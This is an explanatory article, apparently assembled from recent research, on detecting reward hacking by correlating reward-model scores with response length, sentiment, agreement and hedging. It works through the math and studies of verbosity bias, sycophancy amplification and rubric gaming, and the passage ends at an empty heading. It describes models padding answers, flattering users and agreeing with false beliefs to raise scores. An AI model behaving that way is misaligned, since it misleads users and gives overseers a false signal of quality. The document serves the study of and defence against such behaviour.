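# Detecting reward hacking by correlating reward with length, sentiment, agreement and hedging

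## How the check works and what it assumes

Developers commonly finish training a language model by optimizing it for a numerical score, called the reward. The model can raise this score in ways that have little to do with better answers, such as writing more, sounding cheerful, agreeing with the user, or dropping words like "perhaps". One way to check for this reward hacking is to measure length, sentiment, agreement and hedging in a batch of responses and compute how closely each one correlates with the reward. The check doesn't require access to the internals of the language model or the model that scores it. The results are hard to interpret because a longer, warmer or firmer answer is sometimes a better one.

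### Reward models, policies and reward hacking

The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people mark which of the two they like better. Training then adjusts the network until the chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, then

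P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 0.2 gives it about 55 per cent. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt would not change the formula's predictions. Preference data therefore fix a reward model only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. This means that a reward of 3 on one prompt and a reward of 1 on another are not comparable.

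The language model under training goes by the name of policy. For each prompt it is a probability distribution over responses, and reinforcement learning moves probability towards the responses with high reward. Left unrestrained, this can push the policy into repetitive or odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the starting model. For each prompt, training aims to maximise

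average reward − (1/t) × KL(policy, starting model)

where t stands for the strength of optimisation. A small t means a heavy penalty and a policy that stays close to home. Some developers skip the training and use best-of-N instead: they draw N responses from the starting model and keep the one with the highest reward.

Rewards can come from AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests, as well as from human choices. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all of these share a weakness. Each is a simplified stand-in for what the developers want, and strong optimisation exploits the differences between the two. Reward hacking occurs when the score goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the real objective to get worse. They class verbosity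 and sycophancy as the most common kind, in which a model exploits superficial traits that go along with high scores but do not cause success at the task.

### The procedure

1. Pick a set of prompts that resembles the policy's training prompts, and draw several responses to each one.
2. Run the reward model on every response.
3. Measure the length, sentiment, agreement and hedging of every response.
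4. For each prompt separately, correlate each feature with the reward. Average the results over prompts.
5. Read the responses at the extremes: the highest and lowest rewards for a prompt, and the cases that break the pattern, such as a very long response with a poor score.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran almost exactly this check for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight, and averaged the correlations across prompts. For ordinary reward models trained on three different datasets, the averages were between 0.55 and 0.72.

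A large correlation is a reason to flag a case for investigation, but it doesn't establish that reward hacking has occurred. The threshold for a flag depends partly on sampling error, because a correlation computed from eight responses to a single prompt is noisy.

Step 5 is easy to skip but worth doing. A correlation reduces many points to one number, which can look acceptable even when a few bizarre responses receive the highest rewards, and optimisation will push the model towards those responses.

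The responses in step 1 can come from an audit set or from the policy itself. An audit set is a fixed collection of responses, often from many different systems, that people use to examine a reward model. People can use the same set to compare reward models, but it may contain few responses like the policy's, and the policy's output changes during training.

### Measuring the four features

Length is the easiest of the four features to measure. Most researchers count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, though words or characters work nearly as well. If many responses stop at the maximum length set for generation, they all get the same count, which shrinks the correlation for a reason unrelated to the reward model.

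The standard tool for measuring sentiment is a classifier, a small model that learns from texts labelled positive or negative and returns the probability that a new text is positive. Its score depends on subject matter as well as tone, so an accurate answer about the symptoms of sepsis will score lower than an accurate answer about beach holidays. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes most of this problem, because the responses share a subject.

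Agreement can be measured only when the user has taken a position, so the prompts must contain one. A common method is to add a line like "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to an ordinary question. A second language model then reads the prompt and response and labels whether the response endorses the user's view. The label should not depend on whether the view is correct. Sycophancy is agreement given whether or not the user is right, so distinguishing it from accuracy requires both prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong.

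The link between agreement and length can differ between two reasonable measures of agreement. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where other users had found the poster at fault. Open-ended responses that an LLM judge labelled as endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controls for model and prompt. When they asked the same models for only a verdict, the link between siding with the poster and length was too weak to distinguish from zero.

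A crude way to measure hedging is to count phrases from a list, such as "perhaps", "might", "I believe" and "it is possible that". The count should be a rate per hundred words, because longer responses tend to contain more of these phrases. Word lists also make mistakes, since "may" can give permission and a response can quote someone else's doubts. A judge model handles these cases better, but it takes more compute and makes errors of its own. Either method should measure expressed uncertainty, not vagueness. It should count "I'm about 70 per cent sure that it was 1912" as hedged even though the claim is specific, and it should not count "many factors played a role", which is vague but expresses no doubt.

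A cleaner test for hedging doesn't require measuring how much a response hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, wrote each answer twice, once as "The answer is ..." and once as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...", and compared the rewards. Two versions of a response that differ as nearly as possible in only one feature are called a counterfactual pair. This test is less realistic because a policy expresses doubt in many ways and a fixed opening phrase covers only one of them.

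### The correlation coefficients

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how well a straight line fits. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it picks up any consistent rise or fall, even if it is curved, and a few extreme values cannot dominate it. Point-biserial correlation is the Pearson correlation when one quantity is a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, as agreement often is.

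The point-biserial correlation applies when agreement is coded as 1 for responses that agree with the user and 0 for the rest. If a share p of the responses agree, the covariance between agreement and reward is p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward, agreeing responses minus the rest. The covariance is therefore positive if agreeing responses score higher on average and negative if they score lower.

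If all eight responses to a prompt agree with the user, agreement does not vary, so its correlation with reward is undefined for that prompt. It is sensible to leave such prompts out of the average and report how many were excluded.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Pooling the responses to all prompts and computing a single correlation can give a misleading result, as a small example shows.

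| Prompt | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 |
| A | 30 | 0.8 |
| A | 40 | 0.6 |
| B | 220 | 3.0 |
| B | 230 | 2.8 |
| B | 240 | 2.6 |

For both prompt A and prompt B, reward falls by 0.2 for every ten extra words, and the within-prompt correlation is −1. The pooled Pearson correlation is nevertheless about +0.97, which could be mistaken for a severe bias toward longer responses.

The positive pooled correlation comes from the difference between the prompts. Over the six responses, the average length is 130 words and the average reward is 1.8. Multiplying each response's deviation from the average length by its deviation from the average reward, then adding the products, gives 592. The difference between the prompts contributes +600, because B has longer responses and higher rewards than A, and the differences within the prompts contribute −8. The pooled correlation is still positive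 when computed on ranks, with a Spearman coefficient of about +0.54.

Subtracting 2 from every reward for prompt B has no meaningful effect under the Bradley-Terry formula, because every comparison between two responses to the same prompt comes out as before. The within-prompt correlations stay at −1, but the pooled correlation falls from +0.97 to about −0.08. The pooled correlation is therefore a poor guide to what the reward model has learned.

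Real reward models show the same split. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length bias, which estimates the relation between length and reward and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, it left the four most recent models with negative correlations, and in three of those four the correlation was larger in size than before the correction.

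### Why training follows the within-prompt figure

The objective with the KL penalty has a known solution. For each prompt, the best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by exp(t × reward):

π_t(y) = π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z(t)

Here π₀ is the starting model and Z(t) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At t = 0 the policy is the starting model, and as t grows it puts more and more of its probability on high-reward responses.

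Let g(y) be any feature of a response, say its length. The mean of g under the policy is N(t) / Z(t), where N(t) is the sum of g(y) × π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y)) over all responses. To find how fast this mean changes, differentiate with the quotient rule:

rate of change = N′(t)/Z(t) − [N(t)/Z(t)] × [Z′(t)/Z(t)]

Differentiating exp(t × r) brings down a factor r. So N′/Z is the mean of g × r under the policy, N/Z is the mean of g, and Z′/Z is the mean of r. The rate is therefore the mean of the product minus the product of the means, which is the definition of covariance:

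rate of change of the mean of g = Cov(g, r), under π_t, for that prompt

Averaging over prompts gives the average of the within-prompt covariances. This average does not include differences between prompts, because training can change how the policy responds to a prompt but not which prompt it receives.

In the example, suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses to prompt A the same probability. The within-prompt covariance is then −1.33, so the mean length should fall by about 1.3 words as t goes from 0 to 1. In the exact solution, it falls from 30 words to 28.7 at t = 1 and to 21.5 at t = 10. The mean length for prompt B falls by the same number of words. Responses get shorter on both prompts, although the pooled value of +0.97 would suggest that they get longer.

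The identity concerns covariance. For a single prompt, correlation has the same sign as covariance but doesn't show its size. A correlation of 0.9 between reward and length matters little for behaviour if all the responses to a prompt are within five words of each other in length, so it helps to report the average covariance next to the average correlation. The two averages can even differ in sign, when the correlation is positive for a few prompts with large spreads and negative for many prompts with small spreads, or the reverse.

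### What Shapira and colleagues prove

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes the identity as a lemma in its appendix and applies it to agreement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process described above.) Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the rate of agreement on prompts where the user's stated or implied view is false. Their first theorem gives an exact formula for the total change in any feature at any strength t, which is the covariance, under the starting model, between the feature and exp(t × reward), divided by Z(t). Their second theorem covers weak optimisation. If the covariance between agreement and reward, within prompts and averaged over them, is positive under the starting model, then agreement rises for all sufficiently small t. Their third theorem gives the matching formula for best-of-N, with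 a power of the response's reward rank in place of the exponential.

Under the stated conditions, a positive within-prompt correlation between agreement and reward means that training will initially increase agreement, but these conditions are restrictive. The theorems on training describe the ideal solution of the objective, which actual algorithms only approximate with a network of limited capacity. The simple covariance with reward also determines the direction of change only near the start of training.

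Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, if every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while corrections get 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%, corrections earn 0.1 on average. Agreement has the higher mean reward, so it rises at first. But at t = 1, the average of exp(t × reward) is about 2.7 for agreement and about 221 for corrections, and the policy has shifted towards correcting the user. With eight samples per prompt, the check would usually miss the rare response that causes the reversal. The same reversal can happen with the roles exchanged, so a reassuring correlation at the start does not guarantee a good outcome under strong optimisation. Repeating the check on fresh samples as training proceeds is safer.

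Because of the factor p(1 − p), even a large reward for endorsing a particular false belief has little effect at first if the starting model almost never endorses it.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the people who compare responses. If human choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the mean reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that people choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. People can therefore pick the agreeing response in the great majority of pairs while the learned reward is still higher on average for correcting responses, provided they choose the correcting response by large enough odds in the few remaining pairs.

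They then tested the prediction with public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first, and centred the rewards within each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers split the prompts by which group had the higher mean reward and applied best-of-N with a different model. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on those where the correcting responses had.

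That is good evidence that the sign carries over from one model's responses to another's. I am less confident that the gap measures only agreement, because the two instructions change more than the answer's stance.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that supportive responses may also be more assertive, more positive and less hedged, and that the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the apparent reward for agreement may therefore be a reward for positive tone.

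### The assumption behind the check

The covariance identity does not distinguish good features from bad ones. If g is factual correctness, for example, a positive covariance describes training that works as intended. A correlation shows reward hacking only if the feature adds more to the reward than to the quality of the response.

It helps to write the reward as quality plus error, r = q + e, with quality on the same scale as the reward. Then

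Cov(g, r) = Cov(g, q) + Cov(g, e)

The check estimates the left-hand side, but evidence of a shortcut has to come from the last term. If longer answers to a set of prompts really are better, a perfect reward model's scores will correlate positively with length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge at the outset that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, because longer answers can be more informative. The check can also miss a real fault. If padding makes answers worse, a correlation of zero means that the reward model fails to penalise padding, but the check will not flag it.

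The error term can also be positive for a feature that has no effect of its own on reward. If long responses are usually cheerful and the reward model rewards only cheerfulness, length will still correlate with reward. Regressing reward on all four features together helps separate their effects, to the extent that the features vary independently and their relation to reward is roughly linear.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Nobody observes the true reward, so correlating features with the learned reward cannot establish that a feature is spurious. That requires other information, such as human choices between responses or questions with known answers.

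Fein and colleagues use questions with known answers. For length, they require only that it make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed, and in particular that verbosity alone not lead a reward model to rank a wrong answer above a right one. For hedging, they consider questions that the reward model is able to judge. A plain correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a plain wrong one. Hedging should therefore lower the reward for a right answer and raise it for a wrong one. The correlation between hedging and reward for an excellent reward model would then depend on how often the policy is right, and could be negative on easy questions and positive on hard ones.

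## Length: reward models trained on three preference datasets

By 2023 researchers had often noticed that language models write longer responses after training on human preferences, but most dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for most of the gain in reward on two of their three datasets.

The paper first appeared in 2023 and was later revised. Both versions report the same correlations, reward gains and win rates against the starting model. The revision adds an experiment on harmlessness and drops a head-to-head comparison. Nearly all the experiments use LLaMA-7B, a language model from early 2023, so the numbers are dated, though the methods still work on newer models.

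### The datasets and the correlations

The preferences in the three datasets come from different sources. In WebGPT, people compared two answers to an open-ended question. Stack consists of technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both chat replies, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other counts as preferred without any human comparison.

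For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on example responses and trained a separate reward model on the preference pairs. They then optimised the starting model against that reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a KL penalty.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
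| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens per response before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens per response after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Responses got longer in all three cases, as positive within-prompt correlations would lead one to expect, and on WebGPT they more than doubled.

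A correlation between length and reward does not distinguish padding from a better answer that is also longer, and sample responses show both. One WebGPT question asked why adults don't roll out of bed. The starting model gave a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model wrote seven sentences, mostly padding, which mention the danger of falling, people who simply choose to lie still, and medical conditions that cause movement at night. Another question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a somewhat muddled paragraph about the other options.

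### Splitting the reward gain

The correlation predicts that training will lengthen responses, but it doesn't measure how much of the eventual gain in reward comes from the extra length. To find that out, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that all the responses in a bucket had nearly the same length. Within each bucket they subtracted the mean reward before PPO from the mean reward after it. They averaged these differences over the buckets, weighting each bucket by the number of responses it held before and after training combined:

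gain at equal length = sum over buckets of (share of responses in bucket) × (mean reward after − mean reward before)

The rest of the total gain comes from the shift towards longer buckets. Suppose that before training, 80 out of 100 responses are short, with a mean reward of 0, and 20 are long, with a mean reward of 1. After training, 20 are short, with a mean of 0.1, and 80 are long, with a mean of 1.1. The overall mean has risen by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9, but each bucket's mean has risen by only 0.1, so gain at equal length accounts for about 14 per cent of the improvement.

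| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share gained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share under a heavier KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2 per cent for WebGPT is a rough estimate because it relies on comparing responses of equal length, and few responses after PPO were as short as those before it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as heavy, which kept the mean WebGPT response at 120 tokens. The share was then 15 per cent, though of a total gain of only 0.20. In both analyses, length accounts for most of the improvement.

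Stack is different, possibly because its responses were already close to the maximum length before PPO, which left little room to gain by writing more. The reward for answers to technical questions may also depend on things other than length. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The split does not show whether the reward was deserved. Some of the gain from longer responses may reflect useful information, as in the magnet example, and another shortcut, such as a more confident tone, may account for some of the gain at equal length.

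### Training for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw away the learned reward and trained with PPO on a formula that looks at nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is 1 when a response is exactly the target length and falls equally for longer and shorter responses. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT and 120 for RLCD. For Stack, it is 250 tokens in the latest version of the paper and 200 in the first.

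AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, judged the results by picking the better of two responses to each of 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the starting model, with mean response length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
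| PPO on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that contains no information about quality reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement. On WebGPT, its responses were about half as long as those from the learned reward, which suggests that the hundred or so extra tokens under the learned reward added very little improvement.

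Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may like long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses produced longer text than length-only PPO but won far fewer comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also made responses longer and worse on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive or strange text, so the easiest way for the policy to reach the target length is to write more descriptive answers. If so, some of the benefit credited to human feedback came from the pressure to write more while staying close to ordinary text.

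In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training directly. Length-only policies won 48 per cent of comparisons against the learned-reward policies on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43 per cent on Stack. The Stack reward model had therefore taught the policy something useful that comparisons with the starting model did not show. This fits the larger gain at equal length on Stack.

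### How a slight skew became a strong dependence

Always choosing the longer response picks the preferred one in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, only slightly better than chance. It is odd that a reward model trained on this data has a correlation of 0.72 between reward and length.

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a reward model learned nothing from WebGPT except that the longer answer wins 55.7 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward lead that fits this best is

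ln(0.557 / 0.443) ≈ 0.23

The correlation between length and reward depends on how large the effect of length is compared with everything else the reward model has learned. Even a small skew toward longer responses in the preference data could produce a correlation close to 1 if nothing else influenced the reward. If length and the other influences are independent, the squared correlation is the share of the variance in reward that comes from length. By this rough measure, length accounts for about half of the variation among responses to the same WebGPT prompt, 45 per cent on RLCD and 30 per cent on Stack. WebGPT has the weakest skew of the three datasets but the strongest correlation, so the skew alone doesn't determine the correlation.

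Singhal and colleagues looked for the missing part by following individual preference pairs through training. They trained each reward model for five passes over the data. After each of the last four passes, they subtracted the reward of the other response from the reward of the preferred one, and then they averaged these differences for each pair.

For most pairs, the average lead stayed near zero, meaning that the reward model had learned little about which response was better. In most pairs with a large positive lead, people had preferred the longer response. Where the reward model was confidently wrong, people had usually preferred the shorter one. The reward models learned length because it was the easy pattern in the data, but they made little progress on most of the rest.

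Singhal and colleagues tested this account by changing the training data in two ways. They first balanced the data, discarding pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. On WebGPT, the correlation dropped to −0.13, but accuracy also dropped, to 52.6 per cent, so there is hardly any sign that the reward model had learned anything besides length. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy held up better, at 61.9 per cent.

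For the reward model trained on RLCD, however, the correlation between reward and length remained at 0.62 after balancing, with an accuracy of 73.1 per cent. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias can be hard to remove. The reward model may instead have learned to reward detail, or some other trait that longer replies usually have.

The other change Singhal and colleagues made was to add training pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt is ranked above a preferred response to an unrelated prompt. These pairs teach relevance and have no particular connection with length. Correlations between reward and length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. This is what one would expect if the correlations had been high partly because the reward models had learned little else.

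### Rubric rewards

Many developers have since moved to rewards that don't come from a single model trained on preferences. In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model called the verifier decides which ones a response meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Because the criteria are explicit, this method might seem to leave less room for a crude preference for long answers.

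In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. As training went on, its responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

The structure of the rubrics is a likely reason. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted almost 13,000 criteria by what the verifier has to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2 per cent of the total weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or require something to be left out made up 8.6 per cent. If a rubric had only criteria of the first kind and the verifier applied them correctly, adding a sentence could earn credit but never lose it, so the best policy would be to mention everything the rubric might reward.

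The training results are consistent with this. The rate at which responses met the "contains something" criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the rate for the truth and omission criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Longer responses and those with more factual claims met more of the "contains something" criteria. The same was true on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

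An inaccurate verifier can't be the main cause, because the pattern held with a verifier that agreed with a panel of three frontier models on about 92 per cent of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare responses from before and after training on the medical questions. The judges chose the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

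This is better evidence of reward hacking than a correlation would be, because it includes a separate judgement of quality. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Mahmoud and colleagues call their analysis of the criteria correlational and ran each configuration only once. Changing the balance of the criteria and training again would test the cause more directly. The judges were also language models rather than human readers.

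Some rubric rewards already include a deduction for length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the training reward drops steadily once a response passes 4,096 tokens, by up to 0.5 at the 8,192-token limit. For such rewards, the check should use the score after the deduction, since that is what the policy learns to maximise.

### Reward models that mark long answers down

Reward models can also be biased towards shorter text. In the revised version of *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's data about which of two responses is less harmful, and its within-prompt correlation with length was about −0.3. PPO on this reward did not make responses longer, probably because a short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

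Several recent general-purpose reward models penalize length in a way that is harder to excuse. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check and a solution can be lengthened without changing its answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, which raised the average to 477 words.

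The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose version. If length doesn't matter, the two rates should be equal. The last two columns of the table below show correlations that Fein and colleagues measured separately, over 64 natural responses per prompt, on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval's general instructions.

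| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.297 | +0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.024 | +0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.005 | +0.065 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | +0.030 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.022 | +0.134 |

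The DeBERTa model, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, clearly shows the old bias toward longer solutions. It can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are of similar length, but it scores highest of the five models in the verbose column, where the correct solution is much longer.

The four newer models instead favour shorter responses. The AllenAI model scored an incorrect solution above the correct one on 19 per cent of problems when the correct one was concise and on 44 per cent when it was verbose. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can overcorrect.

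A reward model can reasonably give a somewhat lower reward to a 477-word answer to a school problem that needs 171 words, though the same penalty would be harder to defend on prompts that call for a long answer. The penalty is flawed because it can be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the rewriting may have added clutter or small errors as well as words, and a good reward model should penalize those.

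A reward model can therefore wrongly favour either long or short responses, and a check that looks only for large positive correlations with length would miss a preference for short ones. Subtracting a length penalty from the AllenAI reward would strengthen its preference for short responses on these problems.

The correlations in the table show that this check can be misleading. On GSM8K, the four newer models all have correlations between −0.03 and +0.03, which would suggest no relation, but the controlled test found drops of 7.5 to 25 percentage points. On AlpacaEval, the Skywork models even have positive correlations.

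The gap could arise partly because the natural responses came from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and probably seldom differed in length as much as 171 and 477 words do. Longer natural responses to a mathematics problem may also be correct more often, so a reward for correctness could cancel a penalty for length. The controlled test avoids both problems by keeping the answer fixed and making the text much longer than usual. Policies can reach such lengths during training, as the WebGPT policy did when its responses more than doubled in length, so it is worth rewriting a sample of responses at two or three times their length and scoring them before training starts.

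## Sentiment: film reviews and votes in a chatbot comparison

A response's tone is harder to change in isolation than its length. Padding can triple the length of a mathematics solution without changing the answer, but cheerful wording often comes with agreement, reassurance or a kinder verdict. Sentiment is probably also the least studied of the four features, and there are few published correlations between tone and reward for full-length responses.

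### Positive sentiment, agreement and warmth

Suppose a user writes that their bread came out flat and that they blame a hot oven, when in fact the dough needed longer to rise. A response can show one of these features without the other two:

- Positive sentiment: "Great news, flat bread is easy to fix! Give the dough two more hours and you'll get a beautiful loaf."
- Agreement: "Yes, the oven was too hot. Lower it by 20 degrees."
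- Warmth towards the user: "I'm sorry, that's disheartening after a whole day's work. The oven was fine, but the dough needed longer to rise."

The warm response contradicts the user, and a sentiment classifier might label it negative because of "sorry" and "disheartening". In ordinary responses, warmth, agreement and positive sentiment tend to occur together, so a correlation between sentiment and reward could be due to any of them. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, combines all three.

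### Why one rewrite isn't enough

The simplest way to estimate how much a reward model favors positive tone is to subtract the average reward of negative responses from the average reward of positive ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that this estimate is misleading if the negative responses also contain more typos, since the typos may be lowering the reward. They instead ask GPT-4o to flip the tone of each response and change nothing else.

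GPT-4o doesn't quite manage this. It nearly always corrects typos too, whichever way it is changing the tone. Say that positive tone adds a to the reward and tidying adds c. Comparing each original with its rewrite then gives

negative original: reward of rewrite − reward of original = a + c

positive original: reward of original − reward of rewrite = a − c

If a is 1 and c is 2, the estimated effect of positive tone is 3 for the negative originals and −1 for the positive originals. The average over all the reviews is correct only if the set contains equal numbers of each.

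Reber and colleagues solve this by having GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite back to the original tone, then comparing the two rewrites. GPT-4o has rewritten both, so both are tidy, c cancels, and the difference is a for every response. The two versions also answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't distort the result as they do in a pooled correlation.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whatever the tone. Neither assumption will hold exactly, but the method is cheap enough to try, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

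### Film reviews

Film reviews suit this method because a review can be equally good whether it praises or pans the film. Reber and colleagues used reviews from IMDB and printed eight of them, drawn at random, with scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model. The table shows the scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Review | Original tone | Original | Tone flipped | Flipped back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two close sisters | positive | 101.8 | 94.8 | 107.8 |
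| Night-time soap opera | positive | 82.6 | 67.5 | 86.8 |
| Title from the Lord's Prayer | positive | 96.6 | 84.8 | 102.0 |
| Scenes missing from a DVD | positive | 36.4 | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| *Soylent Green* | positive | 87.9 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| "A 2 instead of a 1" | negative | 87.6 | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Films not to bother with | negative | 89.5 | 95.2 | 85.0 |
| "This movie is ridiculous" | negative | 75.9 | 85.2 | 68.9 |

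The five positive originals average 81.0 and the three negative ones 84.3, a difference of −3.3, so positive tone appears to lower the reward slightly. Comparing each original with a single rewrite gives a difference of +3.8, and the double rewrite gives +7.5.

Eight reviews are far too few to support a conclusion (the standard error of the last figure is about 4), but the full data show the same pattern. In Reber and colleagues' charts for public reward models, the plain difference understates the effect of sentiment. For length, it overstates the bias of a reward model called FsfairX.

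The individual reviews also show a weakness of the method, which is that GPT-4o seems to have sharpened their tone. Four of the five positive reviews had a higher reward after the round trip, and all three negative ones had a lower reward. In one review, which began by wondering whether the film was another of those "idiotic" soap operas, GPT-4o replaced "idiotic" with "intriguing". The +7.5 therefore measures the difference between GPT-4o's versions of positive and negative reviews, and those by ordinary writers may differ less in tone.

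The method works less well on assistant replies, many of which have no tone to flip. In a neutral question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to "the same size", the rewrite changed the phrase to "annoyingly the same size". Another rewrite turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do for a student into a list of what it can't. The reward fell from 106.8 to 38.7, then rose to 109.0 when GPT-4o made the reply positive again. The double rewrite counts this as a large effect of sentiment, but the negative version probably no longer answered the question, so a good reward model should score it lower.

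### When length travels with sentiment

To test the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, which should depend on tone and hardly at all on length. They drew sets of about 9,150 film reviews, with half of each set positive and half long. Across the sets, they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

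If the classifier gave every positive review a reward of 1 and every negative review 0, length would have no effect on the reward. The plain difference between long and short reviews would still rise from 0 in the first set to 0.5 once 75 per cent of the positive reviews were long, and to 1 in the last set. In the experiment, the plain difference did rise in this way, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

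For the same reason, a correlation between sentiment and reward needs at least a control for length.

### One-word answers

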